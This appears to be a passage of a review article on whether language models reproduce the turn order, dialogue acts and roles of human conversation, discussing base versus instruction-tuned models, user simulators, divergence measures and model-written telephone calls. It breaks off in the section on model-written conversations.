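# Whether language models reproduce the order and roles of human conversation

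## What does it mean to take turns, perform acts and keep a role as people do?

In conversation, people mostly speak one at a time, expect answers to their questions, signal that they have heard, and keep to their own roles, as when a patient describes pain and a doctor asks about it. Large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, now hold conversations too. They answer questions as assistants, play clients for trainee counsellors, and write whole dialogues with no person taking part. Their sentences are fluent, but Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), reviewing earlier work in *Transition-Matrix Regularization for Next Dialogue Act Prediction in Counselling Conversations*, write that such models "do not reliably acquire human-like discourse behavior", especially in the sequence of what speakers do and in keeping to a role.

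Whether language models reproduce the order of human conversation and whether they reproduce its roles are separate questions, and a model could do either without the other. A simulated client might answer every question when asked but sound like a second counsellor. Another might seem convincingly distressed but thank the counsellor for advice the counsellor hasn't given yet. Testing for either ability requires terms for what happens in a conversation, which a short invented exchange can introduce.

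### One exchange, line by line

| Line | Speaker | Utterance | Dialogue act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client | Hello. | greet |
| 2 | Counsellor | Hello. | greet |
| 3 | Client | My sister has stopped speaking to me. | inform |
| 4 | Client | Should I write to her? | ask |
| 5 | Counsellor | Did the two of you quarrel? | ask |
| 6 | Client | Yes, over our mother's house. | answer |
| 7 | Counsellor | I see. | acknowledge |
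| 8 | Counsellor | Then a short letter could be a start. | answer |
| 9 | Client | Thank you, I'll try that. | acknowledge |

A *turn* is one speaker's stretch of talk or text before another speaker takes over. The nine lines above make seven turns, because lines 3 and 4 are one turn by the client and lines 7 and 8 are one turn by the counsellor.

A *dialogue act* is what an utterance does in the conversation. The same word can perform different acts: the "yes" in line 6 answers a question, while a "yes" murmured during someone's story only shows that the listener is following. Annotators pick acts from a fixed list. *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction* (Maitra, French and von der Wense, 2025) uses a list of 44 acts made for Switchboard, a corpus of telephone calls between strangers. The list distinguishes between acts such as statements of opinion ("I think it's great"), statements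 of fact and backchannels, which are signals like "uh-huh" that a listener gives without taking over the turn.

An *adjacency pair* is two acts of which the first calls for the second, as a greeting calls for a greeting (lines 1 and 2) and a question for an answer (lines 5 and 6). Despite the name, the two acts need not be adjacent. The client asks a question in line 4, and the counsellor answers it only in line 8, after asking for a missing fact and receiving it. This delay is normal, but it would be a breakdown if the counsellor never came back to the letter.

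A *role* is a speaker's side of the conversation, with the aims and knowledge that belong to it. The client knows about the house and wants advice, and the counsellor has to ask about the house to give that advice. If the client said line 5, the sentence would be just as fluent, but it would not fit the client's role.

Finally, a *transition matrix* records order in bulk. It is a table giving, for each act, how often each other act follows it in a corpus. If $n_{ij}$ counts the times that act $j$ comes straight after act $i$, the entry is

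$$T_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}.$$

In the exchange above, "ask" occurs twice. It is followed once by another "ask" and once by an "answer", so its row holds 0.5 for each. "Acknowledge" follows "answer" both times, so that entry is 1. A real corpus fills the table from thousands of lines, but the table still records only transitions between adjacent lines. It has an entry for line 7 leading to line 8, but none for the link between line 8 and the question it answers, four lines earlier. It also doesn't record who is speaking unless the labels include that information. If "counsellor asks" and "client asks" are separate labels, a client who starts interviewing the counsellor shows up as an unusual transition, so the table covers a good deal of role-keeping as well as order.

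Text hides most of how people take turns. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) describes turn-taking as something the parties manage among themselves, one turn at a time, with sensitivity to the particular person they are addressing. On the telephone people do this by ear and within moments, but in a typed chat they end a turn by pressing send. Experiments on typed conversation therefore show a lot about which act fills a turn and rather little about how a speaker gets one.

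### How a model comes by a role

A language model has no role in a conversation until its input gives it one, most simply through a speaker label. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) wrote each conversation as a script with a label before every turn, ended the script on the label of the person due to speak, and let the model continue. Their software cut the output at the next speaker label. Without that cut, a model can go on to write the other person's reply, so the regular alternation of turns in such an experiment is partly a result of how the experimenters set it up.

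Continuing a script is the natural job of a *base model*, a language model whose only training is to predict text. Kang and colleagues describe it as a mixture of speakers. Write $c$ for the conversation so far, $u$ for the next utterance, and $z$ for everything about the speaker that the text leaves unstated, such as mood, beliefs and aims. Then the distribution of what people would write next is

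$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

The formula can be read as first drawing a speaker who fits the conversation so far, then drawing a line that speaker would write. Training on human text moves the model's distribution towards this one. The argument assumes that the training text is representative of the kind of conversation in question, as Kang and colleagues openly state. This assumption looks weakest for long spoken or confidential conversations. They note that most of the dialogue available for training is short or asynchronous, and report that base models sometimes produce text outside the domain altogether.

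An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. Almost every commercial chatbot is one. It usually receives its role from a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Maitra and colleagues, for example, began theirs with "You are a human, having a conversation with a stranger on telephone". This is a problem because the model already has a role as an assistant, and the prompt adds a second on top of it.

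One of Kang and colleagues' examples shows the difference. A traveller with a private list of wishes is talking to a trip planner, who begins by asking how the traveller is. The real human and the base model both replied that they were fine, thanks. The instruction-tuned model replied that it was good and added, in the same turn, that it was in town for the day and looking for places with outdoor seating that were safe from COVID. Each act is reasonable for a traveller, but the model gave the information before anyone had asked for it, much as a helpful assistant would put everything relevant into one reply. This is a single case picked by the researchers, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

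Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found a similar pattern when they trained base and instruction-tuned models specifically to play users. The instruction-tuned models were harder to convert to the role. The models that started as base models were better at spreading a request over several turns, ending the conversation and sounding like real users, but both kinds were about equally good at keeping to the role and the user's purpose. Assistant training may therefore have a more lasting effect on order and style than on role-keeping, at least in models that are later trained to play users.

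### Assistant, simulated person, author of every line

The word "conversation" covers three quite different jobs for a model, and much confusion in this literature comes from moving results between them.

A model works as an *assistant* when it answers a person as itself. It works as a *simulator of one human* when it plays a single human speaker in a conversation with a person or another system. For example, it may play a client for a trainee counsellor, or act as a *user simulator* on which developers test an assistant before real people use it. One model, or several together, can also be the *author of all speakers*, producing both the client's lines and the counsellor's. No human partner is then present to correct the conversation, so an odd act in one turn becomes the context for the next.

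Maitra and colleagues' study shows how easily a model's job of simulating a person can be confused with its job of answering as itself. They told two models from 2023, both with assistant-style training, to play a human caller, then compared each model's next line with what the real caller had said. They present the comparison as a diagnosis of conversational models in general, but it tests the models only as simulators. The same model might choose quite different acts when answering under its own name, and those choices might be right.

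A simulator should be judged by its likeness to people because its job is to stand in for them. That likeness has to hold across a population, so one believable simulated user is not enough. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) distinguish between simulators that behave in ways real users rarely do and simulators that leave out things real users often do. A simulator whose users are all patient, polite and explicit fails in the second way, even if each of them would pass for a person on their own.

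A model can fool a judge without behaving as people do. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known experiment in which judges, shown a human and a GPT model side by side, took the model for the human 70% of the time. Judges who could not tell the two apart would have chosen the model 50% of the time, so these judges were distinguishing them fairly well but attaching the wrong label. Many readers nevertheless took the result as a pass. A model can earn such a score by always giving the most typically human reply, which no human does.

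The same standard applies when a model writes every line, if the dialogue is meant to represent what people would say to each other. One can then compare the whole conversation with human conversations of the same kind.

Researchers disagree about whether an assistant should be judged by how closely it matches human conversation. Maitra and colleagues count missing acknowledgements among the failures of current models and suggest that mismatches in dialogue acts may help explain why talking to a chatbot sometimes feels unnatural. But the makers of an assistant train it to be consistent and useful, and Kang and colleagues argue that assisting people and simulating them are separate tasks with separate goals. Someone who types a request for a recipe gains nothing from "uh-huh" in reply. It is also unclear which people an assistant should resemble. Its position is closer to that of a librarian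 or a clerk than to that of strangers chatting on the telephone, who are equals with time to fill.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Conversation and its Structure*, hold that concepts from the study of human talk are also useful for analysing conversations between people and models. One can accept this without wanting models to perform each act as often as people do. For assistants, it is probably sensible to judge each act separately. A clarifying question before an ambiguous and demanding task prevents a mistake, whether a person or a model asks it. There is much less reason for a model to produce backchannels, such as "mm-hm", in typed text.

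### Comparing two orders

Suppose conversation consisted of only three acts, which form a cycle: ask, answer, acknowledge, then ask again. At each step, people move forward through the cycle 80% of the time and backward 20% of the time. A model moves each way 50% of the time.

When people and a model ask, answer and acknowledge in different orders, each act can still make up a third of the talk. Comparing only how often each act occurs would then show a perfect match. Kang and colleagues warn that a model can produce informing acts as often as people do, but in the wrong places.

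Counting pairs of neighbouring acts brings the difference out. Three of the six possible pairs go forward and three go in reverse:

| Kind of pair | People, $P$ | Model, $Q$ | Average, $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| each of the 3 forward pairs | 0.8/3 = 0.267 | 0.5/3 = 0.167 | 0.65/3 = 0.217 |
| each of the 3 reverse pairs | 0.2/3 = 0.067 | 0.5/3 = 0.167 | 0.35/3 = 0.117 |

The usual summary of such a table is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. It measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two, and then takes the mean of those two distances:

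$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12 \sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. The three forward pairs have the same probability, so their terms add up to one term with weight 0.8 for people and 0.5 for the model, and likewise for the reverse pairs. The sum for people is

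$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.65} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.35} = 0.2396 - 0.1615 = 0.0782,$$

and for the model

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.65} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.35} = -0.1893 + 0.2573 = 0.0680.$$

(The last digits reflect rounding.) Half of each gives a divergence of 0.073.

Even a divergence per pair that is this small on a scale from 0 to 1 can make whole conversations easy to tell apart, so it should not be read as "93% human". A judge who sees one pair of acts, equally likely to come from people or from the model, does best by answering "people" for a forward pair and "model" for a reverse one, and is right 65% of the time. If the judge instead sees a conversation of thirty steps, each of which goes forward or back independently of the others, people will average 24 forward steps and the model 15. A judge who answers "people" at twenty or more forward steps will then be right about 96% of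 the time.

Divergence also depends on the length of the window. If the steps are independent, the same people and the same model diverge by 0.073 on pairs of acts and by 0.14 on runs of three. A run of three contains a run of two, so when both come from the same stretches of talk, the divergence on the longer window must be at least as large. A rise in divergence from single acts to pairs to triples therefore doesn't prove that a model is especially bad at long-range order, and comparisons between models make sense only at the same window length.

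Papers also report different quantities under the same name. Kang and colleagues report the square root of the quantity above, which would turn the toy example's 0.073 into 0.27. Mehri and colleagues report the quantity without the square root and write "log" without a base. Their largest value is 0.684, just under the maximum of 0.693 for natural logarithms, so they probably used natural logarithms. On that scale, the toy example would score 0.051. Scores from different papers can be ranked together only after they are converted to the same scale.

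### Where the numbers can mislead

Every measure of this sort uses recorded human talk as its reference, but a record contains only one of many acceptable continuations. After line 4 of the exchange, the counsellor could have answered, asked a question in return, or offered sympathy first. Rudolph and colleagues therefore describe the recorded act as "one observed continuation among many valid possibilities".

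This means that the most obvious test, counting how often a model's next act matches the one in the transcript, can favor a model that behaves less like people. In the three-act world, a model that behaved exactly as people do, going forward 80% of the time at random, would match the transcript in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. A model that always went forward would match in 80%, even though people sometimes go the other way. Comparing distributions avoids this problem, but a model can get the overall proportions right while choosing badly in particular places, so the two kinds of test are best read together.

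Hand-labelling thousands of model outputs is expensive, so researchers mostly use an automatic tagger, itself a trained model. The tagger Kang and colleagues used matched the reference labels exactly for 88.6% of the original human turns. If errors at that rate were independent, a run of three turns would be labelled entirely correctly only about 70% of the time. Maitra and colleagues checked 100 pairs of human and model responses by hand and judged that the overall trends held despite the tagger's mistakes. Random errors tend to blur a real difference, but systematic errors are more worrying. A tagger trained on human talk may mislabel a model's long, tidy utterances more often, which would create a false difference or hide a real one.

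Human labels are also open to doubt. In the counselling corpus of Rudolph and colleagues, students labelled the lines and an expert corrected them, but nobody labelled them a second time independently, so the corpus doesn't show how far two people would agree. The conversations were role plays by students, so the human clients in them were people acting as clients.

A study's list of acts limits what it can find. Kang and colleagues' analysis of act order uses 14 labels designed for booking restaurants, hotels and the like. The list includes "thank" and "welcome" but no label for a plain acknowledgement, so the analysis could miss a model that never acknowledged anything. With a longer list, a study can detect more but needs far more data. The counselling scheme's 60 acts give 3,600 possible pairs, but the whole corpus has only 5,457 utterances.

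Two samples of human talk differ from each other, partly by chance, so zero is the wrong benchmark for a model's divergence from people. When two samples of $n$ items each are drawn from the same source and sorted into $k$ categories, their expected divergence is roughly $(k-1)/(4n)$ in natural logarithms. In the toy example, two sets of fifty pairs from the same people would differ by about 0.025 on that scale, or 0.036 in base 2, which is half the gap between people and the model.

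Mehri and colleagues measured this floor. They had a language model describe how each user behaved, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and compared 5,000 real conversations with 5,000 others in which different people pursued similar goals. The divergence was 0.028 for coding tasks and 0.020 for writing tasks, close to the 0.025 expected by chance under the formula. But when they described users only by simple act labels such as "inform", "request" and "affirm", the divergence between real users rose to 0.32 and 0.33. Under a second, more elaborate set of dialogue acts, it was less than 0.03 for the same people, so the rise very likely comes almost entirely from how the simple labels group the conversations. The simulator closest to real users under the simple labels scored 0.51 on coding, which is a much better result when compared with the 0.32 between real users than with zero.

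Kang and colleagues handled the problem by randomly splitting their human corpus in half a hundred times and comparing the halves. For runs of up to three acts, the halves consistently resembled each other more than any model's conversations resembled the human ones. They treated three acts as the longest run the corpus could support.

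## Given a real conversation, do models choose the next act that people choose?

The most direct test is to cut a recorded conversation short, let a model write the next line, and compare its act with that of the real next line. Everything before the cut is human talk, so this narrow test isolates a single decision from the effects of any earlier odd choices by the model.

### Two assistants continue a telephone call

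Maitra and colleagues tested this on what they report were 1,000 Switchboard transcripts. They gave the opening lines of a call to the chat version of Llama 2 13B and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and asked each for the next line. Given only 10 lines, the models often expressed surprise ("Oh wow, that's surprising"), whatever the topic. Given 30, they stayed closer to the subject. When one or both callers averaged fewer than six words a line, the models tended to end the call.

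A classifier then tagged the models' lines and the callers' real ones. After 30 lines of context, the four most common acts had these shares, in percent:

| Act | People | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement other than an opinion | 35.3 | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| Statement of opinion | 23.5 | 36.4 | 35.3 |
| Yes-no question | 18.5 | 27.2 | 29.4 |
| Backchannel | 11.8 | 13.6 | 11.8 |

The models offered opinions and asked questions where people mostly stated facts. In the last row, Mistral's share of backchannels equals the human share and Llama 2's is slightly higher, although Maitra and colleagues write that the models produce too few. They also write that the models produce too little agreement, which is not among the four acts.

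A second set of figures in the same paper does contain a shortfall. For each act, it gives the precision (the share of the model's uses that fell where the caller had used the act too) and the recall (the share of the caller's uses that the model matched). Both fractions have the number of matches on top, so dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{model's uses of the act}}{\text{people's uses of the act}}.$$

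For backchannels, the result is 0.20/0.33, or about 0.6, for Llama 2 and 0.12/0.50, or about 0.24, for Mistral. By this calculation, Mistral produced about a quarter as many backchannels as people did, and one and a half times as many non-opinion statements. But the table shows it making half as many non-opinion statements as people, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same lines.

A very small sample would explain the muddle in the figures. Shares of 1,000 lines would be whole tenths of a percent, but Mistral's unrounded shares were 17.64, 35.29, 29.41 and 11.76 percent, which match 3, 6, 5 and 2 lines out of 17. Llama 2's shares fit 4, 8, 6 and 3 lines out of 22. If the samples were that small, a single line would change an entry in the table by about five percentage points. Both sets of figures show an excess of opinions and yes-no questions for both models, but the size of that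 excess remains uncertain, as does the result for backchannels.

Maitra and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the callers' actual words, using *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. Backchannels were among the acts with the highest perplexity, and opinions had the lowest. This fits the idea that the models rarely predict that a listener will say "uh-huh", but length probably matters too, because the first word of any line is hard to predict and a backchannel has few words after it.

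Both of these 2023 models had been through assistant-style training, so even a clear result couldn't show whether the fault came from language models in general or from that training.

### Before and after assistant training

Kang and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing base models with the tuned versions that the same companies had made from them. They expected a difference because, if a base model is a mixture of speakers, assistant training interferes with the choice of speaker. Developers want one consistent voice whoever is asking, so the speaker's personality stops depending on the conversation. In the formula for the mixture, $p(z \mid c)$ then varies only in things like the speaker's goals. A tuned model playing a hurried tourist would keep the usual assistant's personality and adopt only the tourist's goals. They add that tuned models are quick to treat words in the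 conversation as instructions.

The test of acts used MultiWOZ, a corpus of typed conversations in which one person plays a visitor to Cambridge with a list of wishes and another plays an information service. The models wrote the visitor's next turn at 807 points in 128 conversations, with eight versions each time. A base model received the visitor's goal and the transcript, and a tuned model also received an instruction to continue as the user.

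In one example, the service had just booked a table for eight and given the reference number. The real visitor then asked about colleges to see. The base version of Mistral 24B said "Awesome!" and asked for a college too. The tuned version first asked whether the restaurant could take large groups, which the booking had already settled, and then asked about colleges.

To measure this in bulk, Kang and colleagues labelled every turn with its speaker and its set of acts (a visitor who informs and requests in one turn gets a joint label) and compared runs of one, two and three turns. Their scores are square roots of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and lower means closer to people:

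| Model | One act: base | One act: tuned | Three acts: base | Three acts: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.265 | 0.346 | 0.407 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.330 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.325 | 0.310 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.175 | 0.119 | 0.325 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.190 | 0.138 | 0.338 | 0.343 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.180 | 0.184 | 0.331 | 0.389 |

The tuned Qwen3 models are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply.

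Kang and colleagues conclude that base models better reflect how people act in conversation, with Qwen2.5 as the exception. Their table supports this only weakly. On runs of three acts, the base model is closer to people than the tuned model in four of the six pairs, but the difference is only 0.016 for Mistral and 0.005 for Qwen3 8B, and the scores have no margins of error. Only Llama and Qwen3 14B show a wide gap. On single acts, the tuned model is closer in half the pairs.

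The general level of the scores means little, because people's acts were labeled by hand and the models' acts by an automatic tagger. The tagger disagreed with the hand labels on 11.4% of the human turns, so a model that behaved exactly like people would still score above zero. The divergence can't exceed the share of probability on which two distributions differ, multiplied by the logarithm of 2, and the score is the square root of the divergence. With natural logarithms, the default in the software Kang and colleagues used, tagging errors alone could produce a score of up to $\sqrt{0.114 \times 0.693} \approx 0.28$. Their real contribution is surely smaller, since many mistakes cancel out. They should affect base and tuned models equally, unless the tagger makes more mistakes on one kind of model.

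### Right amounts, wrong places

It also matters that in a run of three acts, only one is the model's. The other two come from the human transcript. Take the runs that end on the model's turn, and write $c$ for the two acts before it and $\pi(c)$ for how often that pair occurs. Since $\pi(c)$ is the same for people and for the model, it cancels inside the logarithms, and the divergence becomes

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \sum_c \pi(c)\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(P(\cdot \mid c),\, Q(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

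So the square of the three-act score is the average distance between the model's choice of act and people's choice in the same situation. The score doesn't measure how well a model orders a conversation it writes itself.

The single-act score ignores the situation, so squaring both scores and subtracting the one-act figure from the three-act figure leaves the part of the divergence that comes from putting acts in the wrong places, along with some noise from the limited sample:

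| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.081 | 0.095 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.077 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.075 | 0.089 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.078 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.077 | 0.117 |

Seen this way, the evidence for Kang and colleagues' claim is more consistent than their comparison suggests. The tuned model places its acts less well in all six pairs, including the two Qwen2.5 pairs, where it made up for this by using each act about as often as people do. The base models differ little from one another, while the tuned ones vary a good deal. Qwen3 14B is the clearest case, because its base and tuned versions come about equally close to the human rate for each act and differ almost entirely in where they place the acts.

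The subtraction uses only published figures from a single corpus, in which conversations follow a fairly predictable course towards a booking. The base and tuned models also had different prompts, so a difference between them could come from the training, the prompt or both. Having a tuned model continue a bare transcript, with no instruction to play a role, would help to separate the two effects.

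### Wording and disclosure

Much of Kang and colleagues' other evidence is stronger than the act scores. Some of it uses MAUVE, a measure that groups human and model utterances by meaning and style and compares how the two sets are spread across those groups. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the sets are indistinguishable. On Reddit comments and two collections of real chats with AI assistants, base models with at least 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored between 0.95 and 0.97, while their tuned versions scored between 0.50 and 0.90.

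The MultiWOZ results are less one-sided. Mistral 24B had a MAUVE score of 0.67 both before and after tuning, Qwen3 14B fell from 0.71 to 0.51, and Qwen2.5 14B rose from 0.71 to 0.75. These scores changed in the same direction as the three-act scores, with Qwen2.5 again the exception. MAUVE doesn't use the act tagger, so the exception is probably due to the models rather than the labelling.

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, so a model that had captured how people write would give their lines about the same perplexity as its own. For the base Qwen2.5 14B on Reddit, perplexity was 12.9 on human comments and 16.5 on the model's own. For the tuned version the figures were 32.2 and 2.8, so it wrote within a narrow range that human comments often fell outside. A model can evidently choose a plausible act and still word it in a way that no visitor would. On MultiWOZ, the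 same tuned model's acts were marginally closer to visitors' than its base's were, but it predicted their words far worse, with a perplexity of 20.1 against 5.1.

The perplexity evidence is less settled than it looks, because Naous and colleagues found the reverse in *Flipping the Dialogue*. Both groups used WildChat, a collection of logged conversations with ChatGPT. Given an outline of what the user wanted, the base version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 48.1 on users' turns, and the tuned version had 21.4. Kang and colleagues report 4.3 and 5.3 for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The tenfold difference between the base models can hardly come from the models themselves. Kang and colleagues presented the conversation as a plain script and scored only later turns, which have plenty of text before them. Opening messages are much harder to predict, and a base model may do badly on a chat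 format that was rare in its training data. Until someone compares the two set-ups directly, perplexity supports Kang and colleagues' argument only when the text is presented their way.

Tuned models also differ from people in the order of their acts, because they say what they want before anyone has asked. In the trip-planning conversations, human travellers expressed 0.9 preferences from their private lists per utterance. Base models expressed 0.9 to 1.2 and tuned models 2.8 to 6.6, which is three to seven times as many as human travellers. The difference is somewhat inflated because another language model did the counting. Kang and colleagues note that tuned models repeat the wording of the list while base models paraphrase it, which makes a tuned model's preferences easier to spot.

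### One model proposes, another selects

Besides straying outside the domain, base models can lose hold of what the speaker wanted over long exchanges. Kang and colleagues' remedy is a *tandem*. The base model writes a set of candidate lines $\mathcal{U}(c)$, and a tuned model, which may not change a word, selects the one it scores highest:

$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_{u \in \mathcal{U}(c)} s(u, c).$$

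In one version, the selecting model first writes down what the speaker believes, wants and intends to do. In a simpler version, it goes through the candidates in order and takes the first that passes a checklist.

The tandem got the best results in the study when the base Mistral 24B proposed and the tuned Qwen3 14B selected, scoring 0.088 on single acts and 0.280 on runs of three. Mistral alone scored 0.181 and 0.330. By the same subtraction as before, about four fifths of the improvement on runs of three comes from more closely matching how often people perform each act, and one fifth comes from placing the acts better.

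Qwen3 14B was among the worst models at choosing acts when it wrote the visitor's lines itself, but when it selected from another model's lines, the results were closer to people's. Assistant training seems to make a model less likely to write a fitting line while leaving it able to recognize one.

The results depend heavily on which models are paired, however. This tandem scored 0.87 on MAUVE for MultiWOZ. When the tuned Qwen3 14B selected among candidates it had written itself, the score fell to 0.10, so selection doesn't help if every candidate sounds like an assistant. With the base Qwen3 14B as the proposer, the score was 0.40, below the 0.71 that this base model reached without a selector. Kang and colleagues report act scores only for the tandem that did best on MAUVE.

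### Training on the user's turns

*Flipping the Dialogue* changed the models' role more thoroughly. Naous and colleagues trained base versions of Llama on 343,951 WildChat conversations to predict the person's turns instead of the assistant's. Each conversation came with a short summary of what the person wanted, which was deliberately vague so that the model had to work out what to reveal and when. A special marker let the model end the conversation. The larger of the resulting models is called UserLM-8b.

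None of the tests of UserLM-8b labels dialogue acts, but two concern order. In one, the model had to stop where the real user had stopped. It was scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model stops too early or carries on too long. UserLM-8b scored 63.5, GPT-4o-mini 15.3 and GPT-4o 1.4. The prompted assistants almost never ended a conversation, even with instructions on how to do it. The other test measured how many words people and models took straight from the summary, as a sign of whether they revealed a request gradually in their own words. The overlap was 1.7% for people, 2.7% for UserLM-8b and 7.7% for GPT-4o.

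Naous and colleagues compared GPT-4o with its smaller version, and the larger model did better on three of their six tests and worse on the other three. This is only weak evidence for their conclusion that "better assistants yield worse simulators". It suggests that making an assistant more capable didn't reliably make it better at simulating a user.

UserLM-8b succeeded after further training too, so further training as such can't be the problem with assistant training. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) directly compared two goals for such training. The first was to produce replies that a judging model scored as close in content to the real one. The judge's scores rose, but the trained model gave less probability to what people had really said, and human judges less often took its replies for the human ones. Letting it reason before answering made this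 worse. The second goal was to give real replies a higher probability, and training for it improved the model on both counts. The first goal is much closer to how developers train assistants. The harm from reasoning is also consistent with the result for Qwen3 14B, the reasoning model that placed acts worst, although one such model proves little.

Assistant training can also be reversed. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a tuned Qwen2.5 14B on the human turns in WildChat to simulate users. They then trained one assistant against this simulator and a second against the same Qwen model prompted to play a user. In a study, 283 people preferred the first assistant to the untrained original 58% of the time. The second won 51% of its comparisons, which is no better than chance. The study measures how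 useful a simulator is, not how well it orders its acts, but the role-played turns evidently lacked something that real users' turns have.

UserLM-8b did poorly in one comparison with human users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked 451 people to play airline and shop customers, and put 31 simulators through the same 165 tasks with the same customer-service agent. On its index of likeness to human users, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, a prompted GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, and UserLM-8b scored 62.0. UserLM-8b differed from people especially in how much information it gave per turn. The index relies on word lists, text patterns and ratings of the service, so it doesn't strictly test the choice of acts. The customers also worked from detailed instructions, whereas UserLM-8b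 had learned from casual chats with vague summaries. Training on human turns probably teaches a model the habits of the people in the data, which may not match those of people doing something else.

In that study, when the agent made a mistake, real customers tended to object, while those simulated by the prompted models tried another approach without objecting.

### Newer models

More recent studies include much stronger models, but most have the model play the user for a whole conversation with an assistant. A poor choice early in the conversation can affect every later turn, which makes the test harder than continuing a human transcript by one turn.

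Mehri and colleagues found that simulators differed most from real users in dialogue acts and style, and less in their requests and the background they supplied. Across all the aspects of behaviour measured, GPT-5.4 diverged from real users by 0.248 on coding and 0.479 on writing, while two groups of real users diverged from each other by less than 0.03. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played a user who wanted help with code, it produced greetings, thanks and farewells, which real users mostly leave out, and rarely gave the curt orders that real users give. Models trained as simulators outperformed other models most on acts and style, although UserLM-8b was trained on the same collection that the test data came from. Mehri and colleagues also tested one base model, Qwen3.5 4B, on the writing task, and it came closer to real users than its tuned version did. This agrees with what Kang and colleagues found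 and uses a newer model, but it compares only one pair of models.

Greater size and general ability have not closed the gap between models and people. On a benchmark of simulated users listed as UserLLM in *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 64.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 67.0, while a 9-billion-parameter simulator trained for the purpose scored 93.3. The small simulator lost its advantage on Sotopia-Hard, a test of social situations where each character has a goal. It scored 66.4 there, and the two large models scored about 70. Another trained simulator, Osim-8B, also scored 93.3 on UserLLM but only 39.1 on Sotopia-Hard.

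Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared six simulators with real users in 351 sessions in which people worked with AI agents on things like web apps and games. No simulator was best on all the measures, which included the mix of dialogue acts, faithfulness to each original user, and whether simulated users ranked the agents the same way real users did.

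They also tested the measures by spoiling a simulator on purpose. When they made simulated users state all their requirements at the start, the mix of acts moved away from that of real users in every sample they drew, so the measure caught the fault. The measures missed the fault when conversations were cut off early, before the simulated users had checked the work. The unspoiled simulator, which ran on GPT-5.6, talked for more turns than people do, and stopping it too soon brought both the length of its conversations and its mix of acts closer to the human figures.

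## When models write a whole conversation, does it run like a human one?

When a model continues a human transcript by one line, people have already opened the conversation, found the topic and set the length of the turns. A model that writes every line has to do all of this and also end the conversation.

### Six versions of 200 telephone calls

Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, tested this on Switchboard, the telephone calls that Maitra and colleagues had used for single lines. For each of 200 real calls, they had a model write a matching one, with the same topic and with speakers of the same gender, age and education. They made six such sets, two each with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one each with the open models Vicuna 13B (trained on chats) and Wayfarer (trained on role play). All four models are now well behind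 the best available.

Every prompt described the two speakers and asked for a 50-turn call that didn't wind down too early. GPT-4 wrote its first set of calls with no further instructions, and they contained so few greetings, goodbyes and signs of listening that the researchers added instructions for the later sets. One asked for small talk at the start and a polite close. Another, used for every later set except one of Claude's, told the model to use "okay", "oh" and "uh-huh" to make the call sound natural.

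GPT-4 and Claude wrote one turn at a time. For each turn, the model received the call so far and a description of the next speaker. The software began every call with a "Hello!" from each side. Vicuna and Wayfarer couldn't keep to single turns, so they wrote each call all at once. Any difference between the two pairs could therefore come from the models or from the procedure.

### Getting to the topic

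People took 12 turns on average to reach the topic they had agreed to discuss, while the models took between 4 and 10. The number of turns also varied much less across the models' calls, with a standard deviation of between 1 and 3 turns, compared with nearly 8 for people.

The models' openings were also uniform. Nearly all of them included "how are you" or a reply to it, even in the GPT-4 set with no instructions about small talk, compared with fewer than 30% of human openings. "Nice to meet you" appeared in 23% of human openings and in more than 80% of those by models with the longer prompt. That prompt asked for such pleasantries, so the high figure is partly a result of the models following instructions. People given a similar task evidently treated both pleasantries as optional.

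The largest difference was in the word "okay", which appeared in 94% of human openings but almost never in the models' openings. People use it to move from the greetings to the topic of the call ("okay, um, well, how do you feel about cooking?"). The models changed to the topic without it, even those that were instructed to use it.

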